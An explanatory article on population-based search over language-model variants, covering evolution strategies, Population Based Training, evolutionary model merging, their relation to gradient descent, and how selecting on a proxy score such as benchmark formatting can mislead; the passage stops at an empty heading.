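# Population-based search over AI model variants, and the risk of selecting on a proxy

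## What does it mean to search over variants of a model?

In population-based search, engineers try to improve an AI model by making many slightly different copies of it, scoring each copy on the same examples and keeping the ones that score best. They often repeat this cycle many times. Since 2025, several research groups have applied the method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Until then, almost everyone had adjusted these models with calculus. The search tends to find copies that score well, but whether those copies are also good depends on how closely the score tracks what the engineers wanted.

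A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A loss measures how badly the model does on a set of examples, so lower is better. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises when that weight increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, each in proportion to its gradient entry and in the opposite direction, because this lowers the loss fastest. Developers first train a language model this way on an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that follows and adapts the model to a particular task or style.

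### Generate, score, select

A variant is a copy of a model that differs from the others in its weights, its training settings, the mixture of parent models that went into it, or the program around it, such as its instructions and tools. The population is all the variants that a search scores and compares in one round. A mutation is a random change that turns one variant (the parent) into another (the offspring). The usual mutation for language models is Gaussian noise, which adds a separate small random number to each weight, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) used noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 for models of up to eight billion weights.

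The search ranks variants by a number called fitness. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) defines fitness as a single evaluation score for a whole model and distinguishes it from the reward a model receives for one answer during training. If a problem has a loss, fitness can be the negative of that loss. For language models, fitness is often the share of a set of problems that the variant gets right.

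Suppose a parent model solves 80 of 200 arithmetic puzzles. The search makes 30 noisy copies of it and runs each on the same puzzles, getting scores from 61 to 88. Methods differ most in how they turn these scores into a new starting point. A genetic algorithm builds the next generation from the copies near the top, sometimes by splicing two of them together. An evolution strategy, in the form now common on language models, keeps none of the 30. It moves the parent's weights by the average of the 30 noise patterns, weighted by score, so that the noise in the 88-point copy moves the parent towards that copy and the noise in the 61-point copy moves it away from that one. Hill climbing tries one random change at a time and keeps each change that does not lower the score.

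The terminology has shifted over the years. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original evolution strategy compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two, which is hill climbing.

The 200 puzzles in the example are the selection set (more often called the "validation set"), the examples the search uses to score variants and choose among them. The winner's score of 88 is partly due to luck with those particular puzzles, so a careful builder tests the winner again on a held-out set, which contains examples not used in training or selection. Xu and colleagues did this with a collection of logic puzzles named Enigmata, training on 161,213 puzzles, comparing variants on 229 and reporting results on another 998. Selection sets tend to be small because the search has to run every variant on them in every round. With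 229 puzzles and a variant that solves about half, chance alone typically shifts the score by about three percentage points.

Builders also want to know how much a variant differs from the original model, regardless of its score. For a given text, let q be the probability the original gives a possible next token and p the probability the variant gives it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the original splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the variant splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37 with natural logarithms. A model can gain on one score and lose a good deal elsewhere, so Qiu and colleagues treat a low divergence as a sign that a fine-tuned model has kept its earlier abilities.

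### One loss, three methods

Suppose a model had only two weights, x and y, and its loss were U = x² + 3y². The best setting is (0,0), where the loss is zero. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) uses this loss as a test case and starts from (1,1), where U = 1 + 3 = 4.

Blind random guessing ignores the starting point and draws each guess from a fixed region, such as the square from −2 to 2 on each axis. If the draw is (−1.5, 0.8), the loss is 2.25 + 1.92 = 4.17, which is worse than 4, so the method discards the guess and draws another from the same square. With two weights, points with a loss below 4 fill 45 per cent of the square, so nearly half of all guesses are improvements. But only about one guess in 220 has a loss below 0.04, and adding weights makes such low losses much rarer. On a bowl-shaped loss like this one with N weights, each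 hundredfold cut in the loss shrinks the target region by a factor of 10 to the power N.

Hill climbing stays near the current point. Suppose the mutation adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight, and draws +0.05 for x and −0.12 for y. The new point is (1.05, 0.88), with a loss of 1.10 + 2.32 = 3.43 after rounding. The loss has fallen, so the search keeps both changes, even though x moved the wrong way. Selection acts on the total loss, and the improvement from y was larger than the harm from x. If the draw had been −0.08 and +0.06, the loss would have risen to 4.22, and the search would have rejected a helpful change in x along with a harmful one in y.

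Gradient descent does not rely on chance. The loss changes at a rate of 2x in x and 6y in y, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (2, 6). With a step size of 0.1, x drops by 0.2 and y by 0.6. The new point is (0.8, 0.4), where the loss is 0.64 + 0.48 = 1.12.

Much of that advantage comes from step length, since the gradient step is 0.63 long and the hill-climbing step is 0.13. A gradient step of length 0.13 reaches a loss of 3.23, compared with 3.43 for the mutation, which was a rather lucky one. Whitelam shows that over many runs, small mutations followed by selection also move down the gradient, though with a lot of noise in other directions. Whitelam recommends using gradients wherever the loss is well behaved, and keeping genetic algorithms for cases where the gradient is missing or unreliable, such as a laboratory experiment where no one has a formula to differentiate.

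Scores for language models often fall between these cases. The model itself has usable gradients, but a count of its correct answers does not, because the count changes in jumps and a tiny change to one weight usually leaves it unchanged. Reinforcement learning, the standard method for fine-tuning on such scores, avoids this problem by sampling many answers and making the high-scoring ones more probable.

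### The score and what it stands for

On the toy problem, a lower U is a better answer by definition, but real scores rarely have that property. The intended quality is what the builders want from the model. A proxy fitness is a score used in place of the intended quality, and it can differ from it.

A hospital that wants a skilled surgeon might hire the applicant with the lowest death rate among past patients. Skill lowers the death rate, but so does turning away the sickest patients, and the longer the list of applicants, the more likely it is to include someone who has done that. A cautious surgeon of ordinary skill can then end up at the top of the list without anyone cheating.

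Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found a mild case of this problem in language models. They added random noise to the weights of pretrained models, kept the copies that scored best on tasks such as school mathematics, and let those copies vote on new questions. Scores rose considerably, partly from better reasoning and partly from better formatting. Small changes in style and layout can raise a variant's benchmark score even if its mathematics has not improved. Gan and Isola found the same mixture of gains in some of the standard training methods they compared against, so the problem is not limited to random search. Better formatting may be a real gain for a builder who feeds the answers into other software, but it makes the improvement misleading for one who wants better mathematics.

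### Origins

Turing (1950) suggested building a "child machine" and educating it instead of programming an adult mind directly. Since nobody could expect the first child machine to be a good one, the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Changes to the machine would correspond to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Turing hoped this process would be faster than evolution, partly because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness is not limited to random changes. A gradient provides similar guidance in numerical form.

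Evolution strategies began as a method for physical experiments. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed them as students at the Technical University of Berlin, and the decisive trial, on a jointed plate in turbulent air, took place in June 1964. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, give the two original rules: change all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and keep the new setting unless it is worse. The same approach later produced a hot-water nozzle whose odd shape worked so well that engineers needed some time to understand why. Schwefel's 1965 thesis, which *A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies* summarises, explains how random changes could beat a gradient method. Without a formula, estimating the gradient for n variables takes at least n + 1 measurements per step, while a random change takes one. On a straight slope with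 two variables, the random strategy gained slightly more ground per measurement (0.342 of a step against 0.333), and its lead grew with the number of variables. Backpropagation removed this handicap for neural networks by computing the whole gradient at once, with only a few times the computation needed to run the network.

John Holland developed genetic algorithms separately, in Ann Arbor, by the mid-1960s. He recounts in *Genetic Algorithms* that earlier attempts to evolve programs relied on mutation and fared poorly. His own method emphasized mating, in which two high-scoring strings of ones and zeros swap segments and their offspring replace low-scoring strings. Mutation flips only about one symbol in 10,000, mainly to stop the population from becoming uniform.

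### The return in 2025

For decades, few researchers thought this kind of search could work on a network with billions of weights. In a paper whose first version dates from September 2025, Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy with a population of 30 to fine-tune every weight of such models. They say earlier work had used 10,000 variants or more on networks of at most a few million weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower figure for the best-known of those earlier studies, from OpenAI in 2017. It puts that study's largest population at 1,440, which is still nearly 50 times the size of Qiu and colleagues' population.

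Evolution strategies are attractive partly because of how developers now fine-tune models for reasoning. A model writes a long answer and gets one score at the end, right or wrong, and reinforcement learning then has to divide the credit among all the tokens. An evolution strategy needs only the score. It also runs the model without computing gradients, which saves a good deal of memory. Sarkar and colleagues add that the work spreads easily over many machines, because the machines need to exchange only one number per variant. The obstacle was the computing resources needed to give every variant its own full set of noise. By building the noise from much smaller matrices, they sped up training a hundredfold for billion-parameter models with large populations, and in one experiment they trained a language model from scratch with a population of 1,048,576. However, *Cooperative Coevolution for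 Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) still describes standard evolution strategies as computationally intensive.

The starting point also matters, because the chance of guessing a billion useful weights from scratch is negligible. Gan and Isola do not dispute this, but they found that around a large pretrained model, a substantial share of random changes improve the score on a given task. In one family of models, that share rose steadily with size, from half a billion weights to 32 billion. They explain this by proposing that specialists for many tasks already lie close to the pretrained weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then matched or exceeded them on most reasoning tasks without changing the weights. They did this by adding a random bias to the model's output scores before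 it picks each token, and they credit the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting. Their results make nearby specialists a doubtful reason for the revival, but the memory savings and the ability to learn from a score alone do not depend on such specialists.

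## How are variants generated, scored and selected in practice?

The recent language-model studies mostly make variants by adding noise to the weights. Other searches train the weights by gradient descent and vary only the hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate (the size of each gradient step). Some searches blend existing models in different proportions. Others keep the model fixed and change the program around it, as with agents that rewrite their own code.

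The number of values a search has to tune depends on what it varies. Adding noise to the weights of an eight-billion-weight model changes eight billion values at once. The searches over training settings described below tune between one and four, and the best-known merging result came from a search over six. A few dozen variants can explore a space that small fairly well. But each variant is still a full-sized model, so tuning fewer values doesn't reduce the compute needed to score it.

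### Choosing the survivors

Truncation selection ranks all the variants and replaces the bottom group with copies of the top group. In a binary tournament, each variant is compared with another chosen at random and becomes a copy of it if the other scored higher. If truncation removes the bottom 20%, a variant in the middle of the ranking survives, but in a tournament that variant has an even chance of meeting a better one, and the tournament replaces half the population per round on average. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, compared the two rules on image generators and found a slight advantage for truncation, though they could not fully explain it. They also used a more cautious rule, under which a variant copies another, randomly chosen variant only if the other's last ten scores are higher on average and the difference passes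 a statistical test.

Elitism means carrying the best variants found so far into the next round unchanged, so the best recorded score never falls. But a variant that scored well by luck also keeps its place, unless the search scores it again on fresh examples.

All of these rules make a population more uniform, because each copy of a winner replaces a variant that differed from it. One remedy is to make variants compete for credit. Suppose each test problem is worth one point, split equally among the variants that solve it. If nine variants solve the same problem, each gets a ninth of a point, while a tenth variant gets a full point for solving a problem that no other variant solves. This lets a specialist survive even if its overall accuracy is mediocre. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) uses competition for resources to keep a varied population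 of models for merging, along with a rule of thumb for picking promising pairs of parents.

An archive protects variety more directly. The builder sorts variants into kinds, for instance by the length of their answers or the task they do best, and keeps the top scorer of each kind, so a new variant has to beat only the current best of its kind. A search with several scores can instead keep the Pareto front, which is the set of variants for which no other variant is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) selects this way when merging models for several languages. A variant that is best in Dutch and poor in Italian is kept, and the builder can decide later how much each language matters.

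### Population Based Training

Population Based Training (PBT), which Jaderberg and colleagues developed at DeepMind, uses gradient descent to improve each model and selection to choose among models. For game-playing agents they used populations of 10 to 80. With truncation selection the cycle runs as follows:

1. Each member trains by gradient descent with its own settings, for between one and ten million steps of play.
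2. The search scores it, here by its average reward over the last ten games or episodes.
3. A member in the bottom 20% discards its weights and settings and copies those of a random member of the top 20%. The others carry on as they were.
4. The new copy multiplies each of its settings by 0.8 or 1.2, at random.
5. Training resumes from the copied weights.

Each copy inherits partly trained weights, so no run restarts from zero and, with enough machines, the whole search takes about as long as training one model. The settings also change during training, so the final model's learning-rate schedule is not fixed in advance.

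Selection requires only a score, which can differ from the loss that gradient descent lowers. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which the true score is 1.2 − (a² + b²) and two members start with both weights at 0.9. One member's gradient responds only to a and the other's only to b. Alone, each member brings one weight to zero and stops at a score of about 0.4. When the weaker member copies the stronger one's weights every four steps and slightly changes the direction of its own gradient, the pair reaches the maximum of 1.2, mostly because of the copying.

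Their translation experiment also used different measures for training and selection. Gradient descent trained 32 English-to-German models on the ordinary loss, while selection used BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations and usually can't be optimized directly by gradient descent. BLEU rose from 23.71 to 24.23 on the selection set and from 22.30 to 22.65 on the test set, so about two thirds of the gain carried over to new text. The comparison model's settings were already heavily tuned, so even a small gain is respectable.

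Gains were larger on games. The population's best agent reached 106% of human performance on a set of 3D mazes and similar tasks, compared with 93% when the same number of agents trained on random settings without copying. On four Atari games, the figure was 181%, compared with 147%. On StarCraft II, it was only 39%, compared with 36%. In the maze experiments, copying weights alone helped somewhat, but copying and adjusting the settings as well helped most. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and sometimes poor results, while 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent gains.

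In *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training*, Wu, Wei and Wu (2020) trained 16 agents to play the board game Go. They had no fixed test to score the agents against, so they held a tournament in which each agent played every other six times, then replaced the bottom three with copies of the top three. Their best agent won up to 74% of its games against ELF OpenGo, a strong open-source program, while an agent trained without population based training levelled off at 47%. An agent's fitness in such a tournament depends on its opponents. Agent A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, so an agent's rank may change when the other agents change, even if it stays the same.

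### When early winners finish last

PBT is greedy, meaning it takes whatever improves the score now. This can backfire when it tunes the learning rate. A high learning rate makes a network's performance noisy but lets the network move a long way. Cutting the rate lets it settle into the nearest good solution, which raises its score at once. Good hand-written schedules delay this cut for much of training. Under PBT, a member that makes the cut early outranks its neighbours at the next comparison, and they become copies of it. Soon the whole population has a low learning rate and can barely move to other solutions.

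Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, compared PBT with a hand-tuned learning-rate schedule on ImageNet, a standard image-classification task. They ran PBT with 50 members, then trained a new network on the best member's learning-rate schedule. It classified 71.7% of test images correctly, while a network trained on the hand-tuned schedule classified 76.6% correctly.

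Their repair, FIRE PBT, splits the population into groups with different fitness functions. The first group competes on current accuracy. For each member of the second group, a separate worker called an evaluator copies the weights and trains them with the first group's settings, and the member is scored on how quickly the copy improves. A network with a high learning rate and a poor current score can therefore win if it improves quickly when the rate drops. More groups can be added, each judged using the settings of the group in front of it. With four groups of eight and 18 evaluators, the resulting schedule reached 76.5%, which removes almost all of the damage but only matches hand-designed schedules. Dalibard and Jaderberg state that the method assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will finish ahead.

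Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, avoid this forecast by waiting longer before judging. They divide 32 agents into four groups of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million training steps respectively. The fast groups adapt quickly, while the slow groups allow more time for a setting's benefits to appear. If an agent in a fast group is doing worse than one in a slower group, it can copy the slower agent's weights and settings. Agents in slower groups can copy only weights from faster ones, so that a fast group's prematurely low learning rate cannot spread to the slow groups.

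The experiments trained simulated robots to move and compared the method with ordinary PBT and random search. In random search, 32 agents train with random, fixed settings and never copy one another. The figures are the best agent's rewards after 50 million and one billion steps.

| Simulated robot | Random search, 50M | PBT, 50M | Multiple frequencies, 50M | Random search, 1B | PBT, 1B | Multiple frequencies, 1B |
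|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

At 50 million steps, PBT and random search performed about equally well. By a billion steps, PBT had fallen behind on four of the five robots, and on Walker2D it had hardly improved. An experimenter who stopped at 50 million steps, the usual length for most of these tasks, would not have seen PBT fall behind. The rewards come from the same evaluations used to rank the agents, so luck probably slightly inflates the reward of the best of the 32 agents, but each evaluation averages 512 episodes and the bias affects all three methods.

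A low learning rate was only part of the problem. Doulazmi and colleagues repeated the experiment with every setting fixed, so selection could only copy weights. Ordinary PBT still fell behind independent agents on some robots, because copying had made the population too uniform. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying alone helped, and PBT did worse when it could also tune the settings. The multiple-frequency version gained substantially without any tuning. Much of the benefit that seems to come from tuning in these methods may therefore come from copying the weights of lucky training runs. Nobody has yet shown whether the multiple-frequency version or FIRE PBT is the better fix. Doulazmi and colleagues left FIRE PBT out of their comparison because it has no public code and its description omits key details.

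### Breeding new models from old ones

Model merging does without training altogether. It starts from several models that developers fine-tuned from the same base model. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model gives a list of changes called a task vector. The simplest merge adds the task vectors back to the base in chosen proportions:

merged weights = base weights + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

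Here τ₁ is the first parent's task vector and λ₁ is the amount of it to include. Hobbyists chose these amounts by intuition until *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) used an evolutionary search to choose them. According to *Evolutionary Model Merge* (2024), Sakana AI's account of the work, the paper was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 and two popular open-source tools adopted the method.

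One search looked for a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese by merging a Japanese model with two English mathematics models. For each parent, the search controlled the strength of its task vector (its changes from the base model) and the fraction of those changes to keep, giving six numbers in all. An evolution strategy called CMA-ES proposed recipes, each a setting of these six numbers. CMA-ES draws each batch of recipes from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards those that scored well. The search tried 1,000 recipes and kept the best.

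Akiba and colleagues measured fitness as accuracy on 1,069 school mathematics problems, translated into Japanese from the test set of GSM8K, a well-known English collection. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. They avoided the GSM8K training set because the mathematics models had already trained on it, so the models' scores there meant little. They kept a separate 250 problems for the final check.

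On those 250 problems, the parents scored 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0%, and the merged model scored 52.0%. The same merging technique with standard settings reached 35.2%, so much of the gain came from the search. Fine-tuning the parents on the same 1,069 problems reached at most 43.2% and usually damaged their general Japanese. The merged model, by contrast, averaged 70.5 on a suite of nine Japanese tasks, up from 66.1 for the Japanese parent. Part of that rise was expected because one of the nine tasks is school mathematics of the kind the search selected on, but scores also improved on some of the other tasks, such as question answering.

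A second kind of search kept the weights fixed and rearranged the layers, the successive stages through which a model processes text. It repeated the parents' combined 64 layers three times in a row, then evolved an on-off switch for each of the resulting 192 layers and factors for rescaling the signal wherever it jumped between layers. This method scored 36.4% alone and 55.2% when one of the parents was the earlier merged model. With 250 test problems, chance shifts a score near 50% by about three points, so the rise from 52.0 to 55.2 is weak evidence of improvement. The general Japanese average fell back to 66.2.

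The language requirement affects how these gains should be interpreted. A mathematics model that reasoned perfectly in English scored zero, and one of those parents solves 83.2% of such problems in English. Akiba and colleagues found that the problems newly solved by a larger layer-rearranged model were mainly ones where the mathematics parent had misunderstood the Japanese question or reasoned wrongly, and ones where it had reasoned correctly but in English. Both are real gains, since the aim was a model that works in Japanese, but only some of the increase is better mathematics. Akiba and colleagues also report that merged models sometimes gave incoherent answers, which they attribute to the parents.

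Later work has mostly tried to search with fewer trials. *EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces random mutation with learned mutation. It records every recipe and its score, and labels the top 30% winners and the rest losers. It trains one small network to turn losing recipes into winning ones and another to reverse the change, which discourages the first from producing the same answer every time. The first network then proposes new recipes, and the best recipes in the entire record form the next population (elitism). After each round, the best merged models become the parents for the next round.

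Jiang and colleagues merged ten versions of a 1.5-billion-weight model, searching separately for each of eight tasks. The merged models' average test score over four runs was 0.421, compared with 0.402 and 0.387 for two rival search methods. With an eight-billion-weight model, the merged models averaged 0.603, only slightly better than the 0.600 from using the best single parent unmerged. The method also did less well when a single merged model had to handle all eight tasks. Jiang and colleagues report an average of 0.380 for that model, but this figure combines selection-set and test scores. Its average on the test questions alone was about 0.355, below the 0.373 for the best single parents.

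One paper helpfully reports selection-set and test scores side by side. In one run on school mathematics, its merged model scored 0.495 on the selection set and 0.434 on the test set, while the model from a rival search scored 0.490 and 0.354. The two models were almost level on the selection set but eight points apart on the test set. The base model, which no search had touched, also dropped, from 0.255 to 0.155, so the 200 selection problems must have been easier than the 1,000 test problems, and the search does not account for all of the fall in scores.

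### What scoring costs

In PBT, scoring often takes little computing compared with training the whole population. The game-playing agents produce rewards as they train, and in the Go experiments a full tournament took 720 games, while each round of training on the full-size board needed 10,000. Each 50-member ImageNet search used as much computing as a single core of Google's specialised AI chips can do in about 200 days.

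Merging reverses these proportions, since making a variant takes only some arithmetic on the weights. *Model Merging* (2026) identifies fitness evaluation as the main bottleneck. Akiba and colleagues' search tested 1,000 recipes on 1,069 problems each, which required more than a million worked solutions. Mencattini and colleagues estimate that this search would take well over a month on one high-end gaming graphics card.

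Bayesian optimisation can save computation by trying fewer recipes. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next recipe. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), it gives competitive results with far fewer evaluations than evolution, especially when the search covers only mixing proportions.

The other way is to use fewer problems. Mencattini and colleagues cut the computation for scoring fiftyfold by testing each candidate on a random 2% of the data, about 20 problems. They predict the remaining results using item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations. It assigns each problem a difficulty and a set of required abilities, and uses a model's abilities to predict how likely it is to answer correctly. They assume that a merged model's abilities are a weighted mixture of its parents', so a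 few answers are enough to estimate the weights. The resulting model was competitive with one evolved on all the data. But in the simpler of their two formulas, observed answers make up only 2% of the estimated score and predictions the other 98%. Selection then depends largely on predicted benchmark results, which can be wrong if merging makes the parents' skills interfere with each other.

Most builders accept a small selection set. Jiang and colleagues used 200 examples for most tasks, 70 for one and 50 for each task in another group. Clean examples can also be scarce. Akiba and colleagues found that the natural training set was useless for scoring. For a score near 50%, the random error is about seven percentage points with 50 examples, three with Xu and colleagues' 229 puzzles, and one and a half with 1,069 examples. Jiang and colleagues' larger experiment scored 160 recipes per task,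 which requires 32,000 answers with 200 examples. The same number of answers would be enough to score only about 30 recipes on a set of 1,069 problems, but each score would have less than half the random error.

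## How are random variation, hill climbing and gradient descent related?

Gaussian noise is as likely to move a model's weights uphill as downhill, so random variation without selection has no consistent direction. Whitelam's derivation shows how selection turns small mutations into movement down the gradient, and estimates how much slower than gradient descent the search should be. The slowdown depends on the shape of the loss, and a model with a billion weights isn't necessarily a billion times slower to train this way.

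### The two parts of a mutation

Whitelam's algorithm makes M offspring by adding noise to one parent, then keeps whichever model has the lowest loss among the parent and its offspring. With M = 1, this is hill climbing.

Any mutation is the sum of a move along the gradient and a move at right angles to it. For the earlier loss U = x² + 3y², the gradient at the point (1, 1) is (2, 6), which has length 6.32. The mutation that added 0.05 to x and subtracted 0.12 from y moves the weights 0.098 straight downhill and 0.085 sideways. On a smooth surface, the loss changes by roughly the length of the gradient times the distance moved along it, which predicts a drop of 0.62. The actual drop was 0.57 because the surface curves upwards along the step. Halving the mutation would halve the predicted drop but quarter the error from curvature, so for small enough mutations the change in loss depends almost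 entirely on the move along the gradient.

In symbols, with g for the gradient and σ for the standard deviation of the noise:

mutation = σ × (u × uphill direction + v)

change in loss ≈ σ × |g| × u

Here u is a random number from a standard bell curve, v is the sideways part and |g| is the length of the gradient. Selection compares losses, and to this approximation the losses differ only through u. The winner is the offspring with the most negative u. Its v is as random as any other offspring's, so over many generations the sideways moves average out to zero. What remains on average is a step straight downhill:

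average move = −σ × c × (g ÷ |g|)

The progress coefficient c is the winner's average downhill distance in units of σ, counting zero when every offspring goes uphill and the parent survives. In hill climbing, half of the mutations go downhill, by 0.80σ on average, and the search rejects the other half, so c = 0.40. With M = 30 offspring, c is 2.04. It grows very slowly after that, approaching √(2 ln M) for very large M, and a million offspring would give only about 4.9.

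At the same mutation size, a population of 30 makes about five times as much progress per generation as hill climbing, but needs 30 times as many evaluations. That may suit a builder with 30 machines that would otherwise sit idle. With one machine, 30 hill-climbing steps in a row would make about six times as much progress as one generation of 30. Larger populations can also use larger mutations, which reduces this advantage but does not eliminate it.

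Dividing g by its length makes this *normalised* gradient descent. An ordinary gradient step shrinks as the slope flattens out near a minimum, but a selected mutation stays the same length unless the search reduces σ. The two methods move in the same direction on average, but their noise differs. Developers usually estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples, so two weights that matter for the same examples tend to move together, whereas mutation noise is independent for every weight.

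### The cost of moving sideways

In a model with a billion weights, even the best of 30 random mutations moves the weights more than 10,000 times as far sideways as downhill. Whether this sideways movement matters depends on the curvature of the loss.

The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the slope for each weight changes as each weight moves. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. For U = x² + 3y² they are 2, along x, and 6, along y. Away from the bottom of a valley, a move of length s along a direction with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by the slope's contribution plus λs²/2. Random noise has no average slope contribution, but it pays the curvature cost in every direction at once, so its average cost is σ²/2 times the sum of all the eigenvalues. Writing S for that sum, one generation changes the loss by roughly

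−σ × c × |g| + ½ × σ² × S

If σ is too small the search barely moves, and if it is too large the curvature cost cancels the gain. The best value is σ = c|g|/S, and the average move is then the same as a gradient step with a learning rate of c²/S. For hill climbing, c² is 1/(2π). Gradient descent only has to avoid overshooting in the steepest direction, so it can use a learning rate of 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. Dividing one rate by the other gives Whitelam's slowdown:

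slowdown = 2π × (sum of the eigenvalues ÷ largest eigenvalue)

The ratio in brackets is the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that are about as steep as the steepest one. For the two-weight loss it is 8/6, or 1.33. If a billion weights all have the same curvature, the effective rank is a billion and hill climbing takes about six billion times as many steps as gradient descent, which is infeasible.

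*On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that the Hessian eigenvalues of trained networks instead follow a power law, with a few large values and a great many close to zero. If the k-th largest eigenvalue is k^−1.3 times the largest, the second is 41% of the largest, the third 24% and the hundredth 0.25%. All billion eigenvalues add up to only 3.9 times the largest, so the slowdown is about 25, and another billion weights would barely change it.

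But the slowdown depends heavily on the exponent. For a billion weights, it would be about 134 if the eigenvalues fell as 1/k, and about 400,000 if they fell as 1/√k. An exponent above 1 keeps the sum from growing without limit as models get larger.

These numbers assume that the mutations are small, that the search measures the loss exactly, and that someone keeps adjusting σ as the gradient shrinks. The formula also compares numbers of steps, although a gradient step takes a few times as much computing as one evaluation. The constant 2π is rough too, because hill climbing rejects about half its mutations. Accounting for this in the calculation above would halve both the sideways noise and the constant.

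A more serious problem for language models is that the formula needs every eigenvalue to be positive. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights and reports extremely large negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downwards. Positive and negative values then cancel in the sum, and the ratio is no longer meaningful as a count. The estimate comes from short passages of text and ten iterations of the algorithm, and the paper presents it as only indicative. Even so, it is reason enough not to treat 25 as a forecast for any real language model. Whitelam's result is a scaling argument that explains how the computation needed for the search can grow much more slowly than the number of weights.

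### How an evolution strategy estimates a gradient

An evolution strategy combines all its variants instead of keeping one, and its link to the gradient is more direct. Let f(w) be the score of a model with weights w, where higher is better. The smoothed score J(w) is the average score of all the noisy copies of w:

J(w) = average of f(w + σv), where v is standard Gaussian noise

Moving w slightly doesn't change the score of any particular set of weights. It moves the cloud of copies, so that copies on one side become more common and those on the other side less common. If w moves by a small amount δ, the copy at w + σv becomes more common by a proportion δ·v/σ, where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The change in the average score is therefore the average of f(w + σv) × δ·v/σ, which means that

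gradient of J = average of f(w + σv) × v ÷ σ

The right-hand side is the score-weighted average of noise patterns that an evolution strategy uses as its update. With a finite population, this average is an estimate. Sarkar and colleagues give the same derivation for their large-population method.

The calculation never differentiates f, so it works for scores that change in jumps. Suppose a model gets a problem wrong, but would get it right if one weight were at least 0.1 higher. The gradient of the score with respect to that weight is zero. With σ = 0.1, the noise raises the weight enough in about 16% of the noisy copies, and those copies get the problem right. The smoothed score therefore has a slope of 2.4 at the current weight, and the update raises the weight.

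Whether the smoothed gradient matches the ordinary one depends on σ. Sarkar and colleagues analysed what happens as the number of weights, d, grows. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, the update approaches the ordinary gradient. If σ shrinks at exactly that rate, the update also retains effects of third and higher derivatives. If it shrinks more slowly, the update grows without limit on some smooth functions. These conditions describe a trend as d grows, so we can't use them to tell whether a particular σ is small enough for a particular model. But the length of a mutation is about σ√d. With the σ of 0.001 that Qiu and colleagues used, that is about 84 for a model with seven billion weights, which is far from obviously small.

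In the simplest version of the analysis by Dailey and colleagues, with a straight slope and exact scores, averaging over more variants doesn't change the expected length of the part of the update along the gradient, but it shrinks the sideways part, whose length is inversely proportional to the square root of the population size. With seven billion weights and 30 variants, the sideways part is still about 15,000 times as long as the part along the gradient. *Hyper-ES* (2026) makes the more general point that unless the population grows exponentially with the number of weights, its members are nearly at right angles to the best direction. The paper proposes searching a much smaller space built from directions already known to help.

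A step nearly at right angles to the best direction is a problem only if the sideways movement does harm. In Dailey and colleagues' model, the harm is proportional to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, as in Whitelam's, and inversely proportional to the population size. Once the population is large enough to make this harm small, adding variants helps little. On a small Sudoku task with a seven-billion-weight model, the gain per update levelled off at a population of about 30.

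Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 noise patterns, shortened to the length of a normal update. The model improved, but less than with the full average. Before shortening, the best of 30 has a downhill part of about 2.04 (the progress coefficient), so for steps of equal length, averaging moves √30/2.04, or 2.7 times, as far along the gradient. The other 29 scores also contain useful information, including the low ones, which indicate directions to avoid.

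### The case for an exponential cost

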